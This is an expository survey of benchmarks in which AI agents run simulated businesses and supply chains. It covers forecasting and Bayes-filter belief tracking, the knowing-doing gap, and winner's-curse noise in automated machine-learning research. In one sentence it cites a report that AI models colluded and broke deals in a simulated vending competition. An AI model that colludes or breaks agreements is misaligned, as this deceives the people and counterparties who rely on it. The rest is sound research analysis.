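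With 18 runs per model and condition, the test could easily have missed modest adaptation. Fable 5.2, one of the models added later, showed an extra rise of 20 points, but the 95% interval ran from −4 to +44. The test also can't detect anything learned before day 14, or any learning in a model that already had full cover by then.

The two most profitable models were Carbon and Astra. Carbon had full cover by day 14 in both normal and customer-loss quarters, and Astra was close to full cover in customer-loss quarters. They probably did well in changed quarters largely because they opened cautiously, as the scripted expert did. Caution was not enough by itself, since Argon also had full cover and averaged only $1,501. Part of Argon's trouble was that it kept trying to save its whole notebook at once, and the simulator rejects notes above a certain length. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went 40 days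 or more without saving anything.

### A software company where everything is connected

In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues gave agents a whole company to run, which involves more decisions than wholesale buying. The agent manages NovaMind, a fictional seller of software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days, starting with no customers and $1 million. It sets prices, advertising, product development, server capacity and customer support, and negotiates with large clients. It works by writing Python programs that call 34 tools and query a database of 19 tables, and can take any number of steps in each simulated week. The score is the cash left at the end, and a balance below zero ends the run.

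The customers come from 26 groups with different budgets and standards. Each has a hidden maximum price and a hidden minimum quality, and the minimum rises with the price. A customer subscribes if a plan meets both limits and cancels when no plan does any longer. The agent never sees satisfaction or willingness to pay and has to infer them from subscriptions, cancellations, support tickets and simulated social media posts. Customers reconsider only when their monthly bill is due, so the full effect of a price rise takes a month to appear. Research projects take an uncertain time to finish, and economic data arrive late.

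An agent could try to manage all this by changing one thing at a time, watching the result and keeping whatever helps. Chen and colleagues designed the simulator to make this difficult. Their formula for the expected number of new customers in a group is roughly

reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × social media × demand surge × (advertising + referrals).

Because the factors multiply, the return on advertising depends on all the others. Suppose an agent raises advertising by 20% in the same weeks that its reputation falls by 20% because of an earlier service failure. If we ignore referrals, the number of new customers is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The agent sees a 4% drop after spending more, and may conclude that advertising doesn't work.

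An action can also reduce its own returns later. A successful advertising campaign brings in more users, and if their usage exceeds the company's server capacity, quality falls for every customer. Some cancel at their next bill, which damages the company's reputation and lowers the return on the next campaign. The same spending looks excellent in the first week and poor six weeks later. The company needed more capacity before the campaign began, and cutting advertising would not fix that shortage.

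The agent also can't keep other conditions constant while it experiments, because tastes drift and rivals respond to what it does. When the company improves its product for everyone, competitors copy part of the improvement and customers come to expect it. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. Agents can target advertising and development at particular groups, so they could compare groups as Argon compared accounts, but reputation spreads between related groups, which would blur the comparison.

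### Results at the software company

Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. No other model finished above the starting $1 million, and four went bankrupt in all three runs. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Judging models by the best of three runs favors those with inconsistent results. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190, and Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each had one bankruptcy. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all 500 days in every run, but the best of their nine runs ended with $365,000.

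A rule-based program with fixed prices finished with $15.8 million, more than any model. It spends fixed amounts on development and advertising for a single customer group and adjusts server capacity to recent usage. The researchers loosely estimate that the most any strategy could earn is about $2.2 billion, so the rule is also far from a good solution.

Shortening the simulation to 50 days didn't help, as none of the models tested finished above the starting balance. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to coordinate decisions even towards a near-term goal, but 50 days may be too short to earn back an investment. In Fable 5's best full-length run, for example, the balance had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 before it recovered.

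Removing the competitors made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a changing market accounts for a good part of the difficulty. The surrounding software also mattered. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse and took fewer steps per simulated day in their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than in the researchers' simple set-up.

### Do agents that forecast do better?

Some of the strongest agents built something close to a world model. On day 231 of its best run, Opus 4.8 wrote a program that grouped customers by joining date and plan, measured each group's cancellation rate at recent renewals, and used those rates to predict the next week's income. The estimated rate was about 3% for early customers on one plan and 100% for later customers on another, so a single average would have been badly wrong for both. Near the end of its best run, Fable 5 wrote a program that tracked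 when each batch of customers would pay and projected the company's cash under several assumptions about cancellations.

Each week, Chen and colleagues also asked every agent to predict its cash balance four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, three of the four models that always went bankrupt. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also spent more of their advertising money on the most effective channel for each customer group, which they had to work out from past sales.

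This is weak evidence that predicting delayed effects helps. The comparison is between two models near the top of the ranking and three at the bottom, and a stronger model will probably be better at forecasting and at most other things too. A company with steady spending is also easier to forecast than one heading erratically towards bankruptcy, so the good forecasts may partly result from good management. To isolate the effect of forecasting, researchers could give the same model a reliable forecasting tool in some runs but not in others.

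Good forecasting code also didn't guarantee a good strategy. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through the run in which it wrote the renewal program, and it became passive once it had built up a cash reserve.

### Where simulated businesses began

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is the best-known predecessor. In it, a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human player, but every model had runs that collapsed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, on which Claude Fable 5 averaged about $5,700. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version with competing machines.

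Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5's record in the two environments. Its vending machine balance grew steadily once it found workable suppliers and products, because it could repeat what worked. At the software company, it had to spend heavily for weeks before seeing any return, so its cash balance could fall even when its strategy was right. An agent that judged each step by its effect on cash would have given up too early.

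### Who put the understanding into the rule?

A program that never learns beat 13 of 16 models at the wholesaler, and another beat all 16 at the software company. Neither program predicts the consequences of its actions in any detail, but the people who wrote them knew how the environments worked. The programs' success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that such businesses require a world model.

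At the wholesaler, the Fixed Buying Rule accounts for sales understating demand when shelves run empty. It also counts goods in transit and covers the delivery time. Someone had to understand all this before writing the rule. The scripted expert adds the wholesalers' experience that losing a restaurant customer costs more than an overpriced crate of tomatoes. Wholesalers presumably learned that from years of dealing with customers, whereas a model has 90 days.

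Giving a model the same knowledge can make a large difference. Bansal and colleagues wrote the correction for empty shelves, along with advice on protecting accounts, into the instructions for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model they were preparing for a training experiment. In one business the model averaged +$1,216 a quarter with these instructions and −$5,087 when the researchers left out the correction. Each average covers only 12 quarters of a single business, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even with the correction, the model was not a good buyer. The leaderboard models that wrote sound forecasts and then ignored them had a different weakness.

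The software company's rule had more help. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it, each over the full 500 days, and kept the best. They used the same random seed as in the agents' runs, so they chose the rule in the same simulated world where they scored it. The rule also picks advertising channels from the simulator's own table of their effectiveness, while the agents had to infer effectiveness from sales data. The rule is therefore also a product of trial and error. Each agent had three runs, and nothing it learned in one carried over to the next.

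The $15.8 million result shows that a simple strategy could do well in that simulated world, but it is weak evidence about whether agents reason badly. The comparison would be fairer if the researchers had run the chosen rule on new random seeds. SMB Bench's rules make a better comparison because they use the same records as the models.

Rules also don't always beat models. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models run a network of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. The agents started with 40,000 yuan, waited about three days for orders, paid for each restocking visit, and couldn't see unmet demand. A standard inventory rule that used only observable information and adjusted its prices by small trials finished with 211,000 yuan. Four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the rule in all three of its runs.

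The same model had trailed the fixed rule at the wholesaler. The vending network may leave a buyer more room to improve on a formula, because it offers a catalogue of 1,372 products and its simulated shoppers prefer fuller machines. Sol kept its machines 89% full, against 65% for the rule. The vending simulator also has no accounts that shrink their orders weeks after a shortage, so a stocking mistake does less lasting harm.

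Censored demand may have held back some of the other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted 0.16% of its stock, the least of the five, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days. An agent's records show spoiled goods but not missed sales, so an agent that responds only to recorded losses will tend to stock too little. The inventory rule wasted about as little while keeping its machines twice as full.

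Shi and colleagues found limited evidence that the models improved with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the simulation than early on, though weather and holidays also changed. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about five weeks, including products that had not sold in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one of them when over 2,000 were already in the warehouse.

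Neither SMB Bench nor CEO-Bench includes human players, so losing to a rule doesn't show how the models compare with people. *MerchantBench*, which simulates a year in online retail, does include them. The best combination of model and agent software ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Some agents failed to respond to delayed feedback or built on wrong assumptions they had stored in memory.

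### Limits of simulated evidence

Bansal and colleagues selected the delayed effects at the wholesaler. They tested 42 candidate tasks and kept a changed condition only if ignoring it cost at least 0.25% of normal revenue in four or more of the six businesses. Four other changes, including a fall in outside demand and a drop in shelf life, failed that test and do not appear. SMB Bench therefore measures how models cope when delayed consequences matter, but it can't show how often they matter to a real wholesaler.

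Simulators also favour fixed rules because their underlying laws don't change. Someone writing a rule for SMB Bench can rely on the same customer behaviour in every run, but a real wholesaler doesn't know in advance how many short deliveries a restaurant will tolerate, and the number may differ between restaurants. CEO-Bench changes more over time, but it reduces the product to a single quality score and leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. All its main results come from one random seed, so they describe only one simulated market.

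Calibrating a simulator on real records only partly helps. SMB Bench takes its shopping patterns from a public dataset of fresh-food sales, but the researchers wrote its rules for customer loss and supplier failure themselves. Shi and colleagues fitted their simulator to six months of sales from 99 real vending machines and checked it against later weeks. It matched total sales to within 0.7%, but its weekly figures for individual machines were off by 47% on average, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated each machine's recent sales. They did not check how simulated shoppers respond to price or weather.

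## A 26-week supply problem in which the causes are hidden

A business may lose money because its buyer misread the situation, or because the buyer read it correctly and then decided badly. The experiments with simulated companies above could not fully separate these two causes. Deb and Krishnan (2026) come closer with the supply problem in *STOCKTAKE*, because they could compute what a careful reasoner would do with the same information the AI agent receives.

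The agent does the purchasing for an electronics importer and tries to minimize total cost over 26 weeks. It starts with 80 units in stock and sells about 20 a week. Each week it reads a dashboard showing stock, shipments in transit, sales, freight rates, waiting times at the port, ship counts at the Suez Canal, supplier scorecards and quality reports. It then orders up to 100 units and chooses a supplier and a route. It must explain its decision in writing before the next week begins, so every run produces 26 written diagnoses.

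Sea freight through Suez costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks. The route around the Cape of Good Hope costs $6 and takes four. Air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week, but only 20 units a week can go by air. Every missed sale costs $20, and every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. An agent that sees a shortage three weeks ahead can prevent it for $4 a unit in freight. An agent that sees it one week ahead pays $15, and one that sees it too late loses $20 on each missed sale. Precautions against a shortage that never comes also cost money.

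### Six hidden causes and two misleading symptoms

Six hidden factors decide what goes wrong: demand, the health of the cheapest supplier, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. Each moves between a normal state and one or more stressed states with fixed probabilities. A clear port, for example, has a 6% chance each week of developing a queue. A queue has a 30% chance of turning into full congestion, which has an 85% chance of lasting another week, up to a limit of eight weeks.

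The agent's actions don't affect these factors, so Deb and Krishnan could fix all the events and readings for a run in advance and give every buyer the same 26 weeks. The agent's orders determine only how much each event costs. Events also make each other worse. For example, a port delay holds up the shipments needed to meet a surge in demand.

Most of the symptoms are noisy. Waiting times at a port with a growing queue and at a clear port differ by a few days, which is about as much as they vary at random. Two symptoms mislead by design. The supplier scorecard reads one level better than the truth, so a failing supplier can look as if it is only slipping. Comparing the scorecard with how much of each order the supplier shipped helps, but rereading it doesn't. The canal's ship counts are exact, but they drop just as sharply in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure. Only the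 next week's count distinguishes the two, because traffic returns to normal after a false alarm.

### From symptoms to a belief state

The calculation that tracked the agent along the row of four squares is a Bayes filter. In the importer's problem, it runs once a week, predicting the hidden state and then correcting that prediction with the new reading.

Each week, a calm canal has a 0.08 probability of moving to a "watch" state, in which trouble is developing. From there it moves to a real closure with probability 0.50 and to a false alarm with probability 0.20. Suppose that otherwise it stays on watch, that ship counts look normal in both calm and watch weeks, and that the agent starts out certain the canal is calm.

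| | Calm | Watch | Closed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, predicted | 0.920 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| Week 1, after a normal count | 0.920 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| Week 2, predicted | 0.846 | 0.098 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| Week 2, after the count crashes | 0 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.286 |

The normal count in week 1 doesn't change the probabilities, because it is equally likely in both possible states. In week 2 the crash in the count rules out the calm and watch states. The filter rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which gives a 0.040 ÷ 0.056 = 71% chance of a real closure. If the count is still low in week 3, a closure is nearly certain.

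The prediction step is easy to overlook, and *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) acknowledges that an earlier version of its algorithm left it out by mistake. Without it, the agent would enter week 2 assigning probability only to the calm and watch states. Neither can produce a crash, so if a crash occurred, every state would get zero probability and the filter could not rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

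With a noisy symptom, the belief changes more gradually. Suppose a slow week at the port is three times as likely when a queue is building as when the port is clear (an invented figure). One slow week then raises the probability of a queue from 6% to about 16%, which is too little to justify an expensive response. Further slow weeks would raise it more.

### When the true state is worth $30

Before it orders, the agent can pay $30 for a briefing that reveals the canal's true state. Suppose the agent has just seen the crash, and that a real closure would last long enough to block the ship the agent is about to send.

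If the closure is real, a ship sent through Suez waits, diverts around the Cape at the Cape price and arrives two weeks later than if it had gone that way from the start. The delay adds at least $2 a unit in holding costs, plus $20 for each lost sale. If it is a false alarm, choosing the Cape wastes $3 a unit, $2 in freight and $1 for the extra week at sea. With the probabilities above, the expected waste is $0.86 a unit for the Cape and at least $1.43 for Suez, so the Cape is the better guess.

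The briefing can save only that $0.86 a unit. On an ordinary order of 20 units this comes to $17, so the briefing isn't worth buying. It pays for itself on orders above 35 units, or when the agent is considering a more expensive precaution. For example, flying in 20 units instead of shipping them by sea costs an extra $220, and a 29% chance of wasting that money is an expected loss of $63. Even then, the agent should buy the briefing only if it can't wait for the next ship count, which will provide the same answer for free.

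### A reference that knows only what the agent knows

Benchmark designers often compare agents with a reference policy that has extra information. *RetailBench* (2026), a supermarket simulation, uses a privileged oracle of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues calculated ideal orders in hindsight from actual demand. An agent's shortfall against such a reference reflects both its mistakes and its lack of information it couldn't have had.

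Deb and Krishnan's oracle has access to the same dashboard as the agent, but not to the hidden state. It runs one Bayes filter for each factor, draws about 200 possible futures from the resulting beliefs, simulates a short list of actions in all of them, and chooses the cheapest. Because the draws are random, the researchers averaged 20 oracle runs for each set of events.

At the other end of the scale they put a floor, the base-stock rule from the beer game with a target of about 93 units. It always uses the same supplier and the Suez route, and it ignores every symptom. An agent's skill score is

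skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) ÷ (floor's cost − oracle's cost),

so 0 means no better than ignoring the symptoms and 1 means as good as the oracle. In one run the floor cost $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26. Scores above 1 are possible because the oracle makes the best bet it can find, and a worse bet sometimes wins.

### Good diagnoses, very different costs

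Four models each ran once on each of 50 sets of events, for 200 runs in all. Of these sets, 12 had brief, separate problems, 15 had long port congestion overlapping a rise in demand ("persistent" stress), and 23 had three or more problems at once. A separate language model read each model's weekly explanations and listed the factors they described as current problems. The last column below covers only the persistent sets and gives the share of weeks in which a model had correctly named an active problem but still ran out of stock.

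| Model | Hidden failures detected | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the floor | Stockouts despite a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 40% |

All four models usually named a problem in the week it began, and the two with the worst scores were the quickest to do so. Models noticed problems much more often here than at the simulated wholesaler, probably in part because Deb and Krishnan's instructions describe all six factors and their symptoms. Yet Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that ignores symptoms. DeepSeek's low average is partly due to some very expensive runs, since its median skill was 0.15.

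The stockout figures are easy to misread. In every model's runs, stockouts were more common in stressed weeks that the model had diagnosed than in those it had missed (34% against 19% for Sonnet, over all 50 sets). Diagnosis doesn't cause the stockouts, because the weeks bad enough to notice are the most likely to empty the shelves, and some shortages follow from orders placed weeks before. The stockout rate also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which an agent keeps its shelves full by paying far too much for protection. Over all 50 sets, Grok had the lowest stockout rate of the four models and Sonnet the highest.

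### Why freezing orders is the costly response

Goods reach the port three weeks after they are ordered, so an order placed while the port is jammed may arrive after it clears. Suppose the port jams in week 1 and clears in week 6. Orders placed in weeks 3, 4 and 5 arrive in weeks 6, 7 and 8 and meet no queue. A buyer might naturally stop ordering until the port clears, because goods stuck in a queue cost money. But if that buyer waits until week 6 to order again, the new order doesn't arrive until week 9, and the buyer has only the goods already in the queue to sell in the meantime.

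The buyer can't know when the port will clear. A jam that has just started has about a 61% chance (0.85³) of still being there in three weeks. Ordering is still usually right, because a unit held at the port costs $3 a week, including a $2 port charge, while a missed sale costs $20. Even a six-week wait would cost only $18.

Claude Sonnet 5 froze in this way in the run that scored 0.26. It diagnosed the congestion in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because it counted the 104 units in transit as "roughly 4–5 weeks of cover". Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had diagnosed. A new sea order couldn't have arrived before week 25, so only air freight could have helped. The stockout lasted four weeks and cost $660 to $823 a week.

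Players of the beer game lose money by ignoring goods on order, whereas Sonnet lost money by counting them in full when they couldn't arrive. The floor has the same weakness. When its shelves are empty it sells nothing, so its stock plus goods on order stays at the target and it orders nothing. This may be why Sonnet beat the floor in this run despite freezing, and why it did better under persistent stress (0.70) than under the other two kinds of stress.

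### Overreacting to a correct diagnosis

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. Within two weeks of its diagnosis, it had locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flown in stock, and ordered 80 units on top of the 117 already in transit, though it was selling only about 20 a week. The canal reopened, but the importer kept paying for the extra goods, and the run scored −1.45.

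Deb and Krishnan see no detection error in that run. However, the model called the disruption "confirmed" in week 4, the first week of the closure. Unless it had bought the briefing, its evidence supported a probability of about 71%. It had named the right problem, but choosing the right response also requires knowing how likely the problem is and how long it will last.

Sonnet also overspent at times. In all nine runs where it did worse than the floor, its spending on air freight exceeded the entire difference in cost. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was overreacting to real problems.

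GPT-5.4 had the best score but made little use of its protective options. In 87% of the sets that contained a price spike, it never fixed its freight rate, and in 63% of the sets with serious quality problems, it never inspected a batch. Not fixing the freight rate looks like a missed opportunity, because an agent can fix a normal rate for free and a spike quadruples it. Skipping inspections was often sensible. Even at the worst quality level, 6% of units are defective, so a batch of 20 contains 1.2 bad units on average. An inspection costs $40 and rescues about 70% of them, which saves about $13 in repairs and at most $17 in lost sales.

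### What the detection rate leaves out

The study's main weakness is that the detection rate ignores false alarms. A model that named all six factors every week would detect everything without delay. The measures exclude weeks in which nothing was wrong, so they don't show how often Grok and DeepSeek reported problems that didn't exist. Deb and Krishnan think these two models overspent on protection, but they base this on reading individual runs, without a breakdown of costs. If the two models also diagnosed too many problems, part of their failure was in perception.

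The grading seems sound. A second grading model agreed with the first on 89% of the labels that affect the results, although the researchers checked only an early batch of runs. A model may also detect something that it leaves out of its written explanation, so true detection could be higher than measured. Each model ran only once on each set of events, and the benchmark covers a single invented product. The researchers also discarded sets of events in which the floor and the oracle cost about the same, so the results describe situations where reading the symptoms lowers costs.

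### Other measurements of the gap

Stating a correct diagnosis and then failing to act on it, or acting on it badly, is called the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) credits two 2024 papers, one by Paglieri and colleagues and one by Ruoss and colleagues, with observing it in language models. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested for it with a bandit problem, in which the player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. They asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open model, to follow a standard method that scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried rarely. The model identified the highest-scoring option in 87% of its decisions. In those cases, it chose that option only 21% of the time and the best of the options it had already tried 58% of the time.

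One remedy is to have the model write a program that carries out the method. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can often write a correct program for a task it fails to perform step by step, and that running the program avoids the problem.

The gap also appears in much newer systems. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 19,663 situations drawn from games, customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. For each situation, they asked the system to choose the next action and, separately, to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked. Each of the six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the situations where it chose a wrong action.

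That share is less striking than it sounds, because good systems rarely misread anything. GPT-6.1 Sol got all the facts right in 94% of situations. It chose the wrong action in about 10% of those situations, compared with 30% of the ones where it got a fact wrong. A bad decision was therefore about three times as likely after a misreading, but misreadings were too rare to account for most bad decisions. The same reasoning applies to Deb and Krishnan's models, which detected most problems and so were bound to make most of their mistakes after a correct diagnosis.

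*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss from a single decision in two. In the canal example with an order of 20 units, choosing Suez has an expected loss of at least $29 compared with choosing when the canal's state is known. Even the best choice would have an expected loss of $17, because the agent doesn't know the canal's state. The other $12 or so is the belief-action gap, the cost of choosing badly given what the agent believes.

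They estimated both parts for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a grid to collect a key and open a door. When the model reasoned before acting, the belief-action gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27 in their units, although its estimated beliefs became vaguer. These figures depend on inferring beliefs and preferences from the model's internal activity, and the fitted preferences predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning, with four moves to choose from.

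Reasoning also helped in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which measured whether models that recognised the need for a tool went on to use one. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B recognised the need without using a tool more often than it used one without recognising the need, by 42.58 points. For the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found both unnecessary and missed tool calls among four small models. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B mostly called a calculator it didn't need, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to call one it did need.

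*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that models making cancer-treatment decisions had the relevant knowledge but failed to commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment, so a low rate isn't always a good sign. Deb and Krishnan's stockout rate has the same flaw, since a model can lower it by overspending.

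### Would a better belief help?

If the models already know what is wrong, telling them more about the current situation should help little. Some experiments support this. Li and colleagues gave their systems the correct answers to the factual questions, and accuracy rose by at most 7 points for all but two of them. In a simulated household, telling one system its next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while telling it facts raised it by at most 5 points.

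In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) read three open models' beliefs about an opponent from the models' internal activity. In a repeated game, playing the best response to those beliefs would have earned more than the models' own choices in about 95% of games. But writing the beliefs into the prompt didn't reliably improve the models' results.

Chattopadhayay and Halder found the opposite. They ran a Bayes filter outside the language model and showed the model only the resulting probabilities, not the history of actions and observations. This improved its results on two tasks, in a comparison that included a model that tracked its beliefs in words. One task was the Tiger problem, in which a player listens for noisy clues about which of two doors hides a tiger and then opens one. In that task, the probabilities almost determine the best action, which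 is to keep listening until fairly sure where the tiger is and then open the other door.

The importer's agent can't decide how much to order just from knowing that the port is congested. It also has to predict the state of the port and the location of its own shipments three weeks ahead. Sonnet diagnosed the congestion correctly but misjudged the effects of its orders. A more accurate belief about the present wouldn't have corrected that, but a better prediction of the effects might have, and so might a simple rule to keep ordering during congestion. In this environment, the case for a world model rests more on predicting the effects of actions than on working out the hidden state.

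Deb and Krishnan's oracle knows the true probabilities, including how long congestion tends to last, while the agents had only a description in words. So some of the agents' shortfall may come from not knowing these numbers. This can't explain the range from 0.62 to −0.23 across the four models, because they all had the same description. But it may partly explain why even GPT-5.4 closed less than two-thirds of the gap between the floor and the oracle. Giving the agents the probability tables in some runs, and the filter's beliefs in others, would show how much each helps.

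## Automated machine-learning research: choosing the best of many noisy results

An AI agent that does machine-learning research writes a program to train a model, runs it, reads the score and changes the program. Results often arrive within minutes, much faster than in the importer's problem, and the agent can usually repeat an experiment. But scores vary by chance, and an agent that runs hundreds of experiments uses them to choose the best result.

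The best-known example is autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. As VentureBeat describes it, the agent gets the training script of a small language model and about five minutes of computing per experiment. It changes the script, trains the model and measures the loss, or prediction error, on validation data, which is kept out of training. It keeps the change if the loss falls, undoes it otherwise, and then tries another. One overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. A later two-day run of about 700 experiments produced 20 changes, and Fortune (2026) reports that applying them to a larger model made it train 11% faster.

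In *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), researchers trained eight recipes with at least three random seeds each to measure how much the loss varies by chance in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers. (A seed fixes a program's random choices, here the model's starting weights.) The same recipe's loss had a standard deviation of 0.038 across seeds, more than the 0.028 improvement that Karpathy's agent made overnight. The comparison is loose because his hardware and model were different, and the noise in his setup may well be smaller. Two of the changes the researchers tested improved the loss by about nine and three times the noise, so a single run was probably enough to detect them, but it would not be enough to detect a change a tenth as large.

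### Why the best score overstates the method

Each measured score is the sum of a program's true quality and an error. The program with the highest score among many is probably better than average, but its error is probably also positive, so its score overstates its true quality. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

Suppose an agent tests 100 candidate programs. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measurement adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 3.5 points above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average only half of that lead, about 1.8 points, reflects higher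 true quality.

In general, if s is the standard deviation of true quality, e that of the error, and m the average value of the largest draw in standard deviations, then

measured lead = m × √(s² + e²), and

true lead = m × s² ÷ √(s² + e²).

This simplifies a result from Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Running each candidate r times and averaging the scores divides e by √r. The table shows how an agent might allocate 100 runs when the error has a standard deviation of 3 points.

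| Candidates | Runs of each | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 2 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The plan with the highest score gives the worst program. Testing 400 candidates once each would raise the true lead only to about 0.9, which is still less than testing 25 candidates four times, with a quarter as many runs. Repetition eventually stops helping too, because five candidates leave little to choose from. With an error of 1 point, it hardly matters how the runs are divided between candidates and repeats. Testing 100 candidates once gives a true lead of 1.8, and so does testing 25 candidates four times. An agent therefore needs to know how noisy its results are, which it can find out by running an unchanged program several times.

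The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. If all the candidates take the same test and it happens to be easy, every score rises and the ranking stays the same, so only errors specific to each candidate can change it. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) corrects for this in its analysis of Orcetra, a system that builds models automatically and reported the highest of its candidates' test scores. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best competitor was smaller than the inflation predicted from picking the maximum.

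### Improvements that are only luck

Autoresearch compares one new program at a time with the best so far, but the same problem builds up over a run. Suppose 700 changes have no effect. The first change beats the starting score half the time, the second has the best of the three scores a third of the time, and so on. On average, the agent will keep 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about six, of the changes, and the final score will look about three standard deviations of noise better than the starting score.

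Some of Karpathy's 20 changes may therefore have looked like improvements only by luck. The 11% speed-up is good evidence that the set as a whole works, because it comes from a separate measurement on a different model, but it doesn't show that all 20 changes contribute.

The figure of six is low because each change must beat an old score that was lucky. If the agent reran its current best program before every comparison, about half of the useless changes would pass. Hu and Tang call this effect of the old score "lock-in" and suggest that it may also block real improvements. Requiring a minimum margin of improvement helps, but not enough when each change gets only one run. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged code, which estimated that a one-seed check with such a margin would still accept about one useless change in seven.

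Noise matters more as a project matures, because the easy improvements come first. *Rehearse* (2026) analyses logs from an automated research system. In the first two rounds, 70% of the agent's changes improved the score, and the successful ones improved it by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, 43% of changes improved the score, and the average gain among those was 0.3%. Detecting an effect twelve times smaller with the same confidence takes 144 times as many repeats. If each late change had only one run, much of that 43% could be chance, since a change with no real effect scores higher about half the time.

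### What agents lose when they choose

With MLE-bench, a widely used test of research agents, researchers can measure how much bad choices hurt an agent's results. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes how the benchmark turns 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models, into tasks for agents. It splits each competition's original training data into new training data and a private test set, and ranks the agent's submission against the human entrants.

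Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, ran several search strategies on 22 of these competitions for 24 hours each. The agents scored every candidate by cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and averaging the scores over all five such splits. They submitted the candidate with the best average, and the strongest agent won a medal in 47.7% of attempts. The researchers calculated that the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the strategy, if each agent had submitted the candidate with the best private test score. For an older agent, AIDE, validation results kept improving over the 24 hours while test results levelled off and then fell slightly.

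An agent couldn't recover all of those 9 to 13 points, because the candidate with the best test score is partly lucky. In 576 runs on two tasks from *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the best version in hindsight beat the submitted one by 0.028 on the benchmark's reward scale, but on one of the tasks about half of that gain was grading noise. Submitting the version with the best score available to the agent changed the result by −0.0008, which is indistinguishable from zero.

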